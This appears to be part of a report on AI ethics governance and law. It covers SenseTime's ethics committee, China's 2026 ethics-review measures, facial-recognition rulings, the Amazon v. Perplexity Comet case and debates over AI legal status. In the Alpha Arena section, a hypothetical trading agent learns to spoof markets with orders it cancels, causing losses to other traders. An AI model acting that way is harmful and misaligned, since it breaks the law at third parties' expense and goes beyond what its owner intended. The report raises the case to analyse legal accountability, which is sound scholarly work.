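A company can also set up a committee for show. Yang Jin and Du Yanyong (2025), in *人工智能伦理漂洗现象及其治理*, define "ethics washing" as having a hypocritical motive and a false result. They attribute it partly to producers' pursuit of profit and to the gap between what producers and outsiders know. Megvii is an obvious candidate, since it listed a committee member who said he had never joined.

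SenseTime (商汤科技), a Chinese AI company listed in Hong Kong, published a fuller account of its own committee in 2022. It set up the committee in January 2020, with four executives and two outside experts, and made it answerable to the board. A vice president chairs it. The company evaluates risk with 36 indicators under 11 headings, including privacy, reliability and freedom from bias. It grades products from E0 (no ethical risk) to E4 (prohibited). Every AI product must go through ethics review at the start of the project, at release and during operation.

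On paper this is very close to what Guo proposed. But the company doesn't say how many products the committee refused or changed, and it gives no example of a product in any grade, so outsiders can't tell whether anything has ever received an E4. The account is decent evidence that SenseTime built a procedure, which is more than most companies had done, but almost no evidence that the company ever lost a sale because of it. A yearly count of products by grade, with the reasons for each refusal, would help distinguish a working committee from ethics washing.

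### China's rules on ethics review

China's trial measures on AI ethics review date from 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China*, and the industry ministry announced them on 3 April. Their articles impose duties, although Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) calls the measures a guideline in English.

The duty to have a committee is based on *科技伦理审查办法（试行）* (2023), the general measures on ethics review in science. Under these measures, AI organizations need a committee only if their research touches ethically sensitive fields. An organization without a suitable committee can commission an outside service center.

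Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* contains an unofficial translation of all 37 articles. The procedure runs as follows:

- The head of a project submits its plan, including the algorithms and the sources of data, with a risk assessment and an emergency plan.
- At least five committee members meet to consider human well-being, fairness, controllability, transparency, accountability and privacy. Two members are enough for low-risk projects.
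- The committee approves the project, asks for changes or refuses it, normally within 30 days. The applicant has three working days to appeal, to the same committee.
- After approval, the project head must promptly report changes in risk. The committee reviews the project again at least every 12 months as a rule, and can suspend or end it.

High-risk projects that also need a second review by outside experts receive follow-up at least every six months. The list of these projects includes highly autonomous systems in dangerous settings, human–machine systems that strongly affect behavior, emotions or health, and systems able to influence public opinion or mobilize society. It would probably cover both self-driving software and a large news recommender.

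The recommender may not need the second review, however. Article 26 waives it for projects that must already be registered or approved under the rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media or generative AI, provided those checks include ethics. The industry ministry's *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026) explains the exemption as a way to reduce the burden on companies. How much protection is lost depends on how seriously the other regulator takes ethics.

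The follow-up reviews come closest to Guo's idea, but they are slow for software that changes every week. In the invented example, celebrity news took over the reader's feed in twenty weeks, before even a six-month review would be due. The rules would work there only if the company itself monitored the feed and reported the change.

Under the measures, organizations send annual reports to a national platform, but no article in the translation requires them to publish their committees' individual decisions. Committees must include experts in technology, its applications, ethics and law, but the articles don't require any members from among the people the system will affect. Those people can use the channels for reporting violations. For penalties, the measures refer to existing laws on cybersecurity, data, personal information and scientific progress.

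Officials are still working out how to apply this. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reported in May that trials would begin in provinces with national pilot zones for AI. Beijing News's *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查* (2026) reported that, as of 26 August, the industry ministry was organizing reviews in several cities.

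## Why legal concepts must change: facial recognition, courts and AI agents

Guo's argument for new legal concepts rests mainly on AI agents, but facial recognition raised a related problem several years earlier. The law relies on consent, but people often cannot refuse a face scan without losing a service they need. Guo wrote about the technology in "Facial Recognition in China" (University of Pennsylvania Journal of Law and Social Change, 2021) with Yan Luo, the Covington & Burling partner who was also an expert in China's AI ethics standards group.

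In *FRT Regulation in China*, Lee and Zhou (2025) cite the article on the growing number of state-owned enterprises that record people's faces when providing services such as telecommunications, banking and transport. They also cite it for the point that legislators would find it very costly to undo systems that other parts of the state have ordered. Both points may help explain why later Chinese rules put conditions on facial recognition but left most of it in place.

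### Facial recognition and the limits of consent

China had no law on facial recognition until its Civil Code took effect in January 2021. The Code requires informed consent and a limited purpose for using personal information. That August, an interpretation by the Supreme People's Court restricted face scans in places such as hotels, shopping malls and airports, and strengthened people's claims to damages. The Personal Information Protection Law followed in November. It classes biometric data as sensitive, so an organization that relies on consent must get separate consent to process such data.

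Guo Bing's lawsuit against Hangzhou Safari Park was an early test of these ideas. He had bought an annual pass, and the park then changed its entrance policy to require a face scan. A district court found a breach of contract but no data violation, because he had agreed to a photograph when he bought the pass. In April 2021 an appeal court also held the park liable for using his facial data without consent, but it did not accept his argument that the park's use of the technology was unlawful in itself.

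Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, had less success against a public body. In 2019 she objected to a plan for facial recognition in Beijing's subway. She argued that the transit agency had no authority to adopt the plan without a public hearing, and that the system treated every passenger as a potential criminal. Weibo, the social network where she posted, suspended her account soon after. The agency waited nearly two years, then introduced the system in several stations as a voluntary express pass.

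Lee and Zhou attribute the difference to the imbalance between companies and the state that MERICS had also found in China's data rules. The Personal Information Protection Law allows identification equipment in public places for public security, a term with no clear limit. The law applies to state agencies, but an agency that breaks it faces only administrative sanctions, while a company may also have to pay damages. The law's text supports their explanation, although two cases are not much evidence and making the subway pass voluntary was a real concession.

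Later rules focused on giving people an alternative to face scans. CBL Translations' *China’s Facial Recognition Laws Explained* describes a recommended national standard from 2022, GB/T 41819, under which companies should not deny other services to users who decline a scan and should limit how often they ask again. Binding measures from the Cyberspace Administration and the Ministry of Public Security took effect on 1 June 2025. The table draws on CSET's English translation, *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025).

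| Rule in the 2025 measures | Exception or limit |
|---|---|
| An organization may not make a face scan the only way to verify identity if another method would serve | Other national rules can override this |
| Anyone who installs the equipment in a public space must need it for public security and put up clear signs | The measures do not define public security |
| Facial data must stay on the device that collects it | The person's separate consent, or another law, can permit transmission |
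| An organization that stores 100,000 people's faces must file details with the authorities within 30 business days | Smaller collections need no filing |
| Organizations must assess the effect on people's rights before they start | None of this applies to research or to training algorithms in China |

The override in the first row matters most for the state-owned firms that Luo and Guo discussed. According to Lee and Zhou, Chinese mobile users must have their faces scanned to buy a new SIM card. If a national rule requires that scan, users lose the right to an alternative in the situation where most people would want it.

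The rules on children became looser on one point. According to Digital Policy Alert's summary of a draft of the 2022 standard, organizations should not use facial recognition to identify children under 14. The 2025 measures allow it with a parent's consent and special handling rules. The measures cite several Chinese laws as their basis but no scholarship, so they contain no evidence that Luo and Guo influenced them.

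Consent also doesn't settle who is responsible for a mistake. The designers of the Beijing subway's facial recognition system meant it to alert station staff automatically. Suppose such a system scans a million passengers a day, 100 of whom are wanted by the police. It recognizes 99 of them and wrongly flags one in every thousand other passengers. Staff then receive about 1,100 alerts, of which only about one in eleven is correct. If a guard detains an innocent passenger, even one who consented to the scan, the guard will blame the alert, and the software company will reply that the guard should have checked it.

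### Guo's argument in 2025

Guo now treats this kind of shared decision as the central problem. In his interview with the Harvard Undergraduate Law Review, he said many ethical principles for AI address specific issues and miss the bigger picture. This is partly a criticism of his own earlier work, since he had helped write such principles.

Guo pointed out that an AI agent that browses a shopping site could also operate in a financial market or take part in customer service disputes. A court that settles one of these disputes may not resolve the others. He thinks that because people and machines now make decisions together, power is shifting and there are "responsibility gaps", harms for which nobody can readily be held to account. He concludes that agency, accountability and the boundary between individual and collective interests need new definitions.

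He makes the argument at greater length in an article, "A New Theory of Rights and Boundaries Between the Collective and Individual". He told the law review in an interview that the article uses a "Delta framework" and the idea of human flourishing to supply the broader background that single disputes lack, but he did not explain the framework. Human flourishing is too general to decide a case, because a shopper and a shop could both appeal to it.

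The title refers to Yan Fu, who translated John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* into Chinese at the start of the twentieth century. Mill argued that society may use force against an individual only to prevent harm to others. To express this in Chinese, Yan Fu coined *qun-ji-quan-jie* (群己权界), the boundary between the rights of the group and those of the self. Guo thinks lawyers are in a similar position today, except that "not all actors are human".

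The comparison works well for the boundary, because Mill's argument depends on telling a person's own conduct from everyone else's. If someone's shopping assistant runs on a company's servers and learned its habits from millions of strangers, it is harder to say whose conduct a purchase is. The comparison works less well for vocabulary. Yan Fu was importing an idea for which Chinese had no settled term, but lawyers already have plenty of words for acting through someone else. Guo still has to show that these words are inadequate, and his two examples are the best places to look for evidence of that.

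### Amazon and the Comet browser

The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, whose assistant can shop on Amazon using a customer's account. Amazon sued Perplexity in federal court in California in November 2025. Guo calls the case "Comet v. Amazon", but Amazon is the plaintiff. The claims concern the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorized access to computers, and a similar California statute (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026). Amazon also accuses Perplexity of breaking a 2024 agreement to pause such shopping and of disguising the assistant as an ordinary Chrome browser, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*.

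On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to stay out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's site while the case continued. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon" (quoted in Engadget, *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*). Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reported that a week later the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended her order before it could take effect.

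On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw the order out, holding that the user, not the AI tool, "accesses" the website (Ropes & Gray, *Tool or Intruder*, 2026). This was the first federal appeals court ruling on how the statute applies to AI agents, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called the tool "uniquely reckless" in a filing (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The ruling covers only the temporary order, so Amazon can still pursue the lawsuit.

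When Comet shops for a user, it can be unclear who makes the decisions. According to the opinion quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), when a user asks for an item, the assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for moving around the site. The user therefore chooses what to look for, but Perplexity's software determines how to find it and, if the request is vague, may in effect choose the product.

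The user saves time and Perplexity can offer a more useful browser, while Amazon loses some control over what customers see before they buy. The public also has an interest. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents* reports that the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union urged the court to reject Amazon's broader reading of the computer-access laws.

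The ruling does not settle who should answer for the assistant's mistakes. Suppose a user asks for one ink cartridge at $30 and the assistant orders twelve, which the seller will not take back. If the purchase counts as the user's own act, she owes $360 and would have to recover the extra $330 from Perplexity, whose terms of service may exclude such claims. A court could still treat entering the site as the user's act and the mistaken order as Perplexity's. The panel noted limits to its holding, according to Mealey's *9th Circuit Vacates Injunction In Amazon Suit Against Perplexity* (2026).

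Guo can fairly point out that the trial judge and the appeals court looked at the same software and disagreed about who was acting. But the appeals court reached a workable answer using a statute from the 1980s. Judges often disagree about how an old word applies to a new machine, and their disagreement alone does not show that the word needs replacing.

### Alpha Arena

Guo's other example is Alpha Arena, which he described to the law review as an experiment on a crypto exchange where AI agents trade autonomously. People have a smaller role than with Comet. They choose the model, the money and the limits, but nobody asks for a particular trade.

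When people set up an agent to trade their own money, it is fairly clear that they should bear the losses, because they chose the risk and would have kept any profit. Responsibility is harder to assign when the agent harms someone else. Suppose an agent trained to make money learns that it can move a price by placing large orders and canceling them. Other traders react to the false demand and lose $50,000. This is spoofing under American commodities law, which defines the offense by the trader's intent to cancel the order before anyone accepts it. The owner never intended that and the developer never thought of it, so a prosecutor may have nobody to charge.

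This is a better example of a responsibility gap than the Comet case, because the offense depends on a state of mind that no person had. A legislature could still close the gap without redefining agency, by requiring owners to monitor canceled orders and penalizing those who don't. This would make ethical risk management a legal requirement.

### Online courts and private AI companies

Guo also asks who decides when courts use AI. He told the law review that China had projects for "smart courts" and online dispute resolution as early as 2017 and 2018. His examples include the Beijing Internet Court and a pilot by the e-commerce company Alibaba that, by his account, processed more than 90 percent of small-claim disputes. He asks whether, if AI systems screen cases and propose decisions, legal authority still lies in public courts that apply rules anyone can know or has moved to private platforms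 and opaque algorithms.

The private platform is more worrying than the public court, where a judge can take responsibility for a ruling even if software drafted it. Alibaba has a commercial interest in the marketplace where the dispute arose, and a buyer who loses a claim for 40 yuan will rarely go to court, so the platform's decision is usually final. The 90 percent figure is not evidence that it decides well. A platform could process every complaint within seconds by always refunding the buyer, at the expense of honest sellers.

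Guo raises a similar question about whose values guide AI models. He expects models from companies such as Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and DeepSeek to spread through finance, social media, public administration and security. Engineers often treat alignment as getting a model to do what its developer intends, but a model could do that and still serve its users badly. A bank may want its lending model to maximize profit, while a regulator wants financial stability and a rejected applicant wants an explanation. Guo does not rank these interests, but he says that law is "ultimately about formally organizing our deepest disagreements", which suggests that he would not leave the ranking to engineers.

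In China, the Party-state will have a large say in how AI companies are governed. Guo compares AI to infrastructure such as electricity, and he expects the next turning point in Chinese corporate governance to include structures for AI companies that satisfy both the market and the Party-state. His research on state-owned enterprises is only a partial guide to these structures, because the state can act as an owner in those enterprises but has to rely more on regulation, contracts and internal Party organizations with a private AI company. Guo leaves open what would protect users if the company and the Party-state agreed to act at users' expense.

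### Existing law or a new legal status

The main argument against Guo is that a machine has no legal standing, so its acts always belong to some person or company. A Canadian tribunal took this view in 2024, after Air Canada's website chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay.

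Existing law can do much on this basis. Employers are already liable for what their staff do at work, and a court could treat a company's AI agent in much the same way. Product liability, which is often strict, covers defective goods, but an agent that handles 10,000 purchases correctly and gets one wrong may not be defective. A victim may also be unable to show whether the model, the user's instructions or a confusing website caused the error. Shifting the burden of proof to the company, which the white paper did not do, would remove many of the responsibility gaps Guo describes without changing the concept of agency.

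Others would go further than Guo. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would make the robots responsible for damage they cause. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant opposed the idea that year, partly because people could use such a status to escape their own liability. For example, if an agent with this status owns $5,000 and causes a loss of $80,000, the victim is $75,000 short and the company behind the agent can deny responsibility. Compulsory insurance would pay the victim without creating a new legal person.

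Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, defend rights for AI systems on a different ground, human safety. They propose letting advanced systems own property, make contracts and bring certain claims in court, so that the systems have more to gain from trade with people than from conflict. Their argument concerns a future with far more independent machines, and it does little to help the shopper with twelve ink cartridges.

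Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues have suggested the more modest change of giving AI agents legal duties without making them legal persons. Spoofing by an agent could then be unlawful even if no human intended it, and a separate rule could make the owner pay. Of these proposals, theirs comes closest to the revision of the concepts of agency and accountability that Guo asks for, and it is most useful for offenses that depend on intent.
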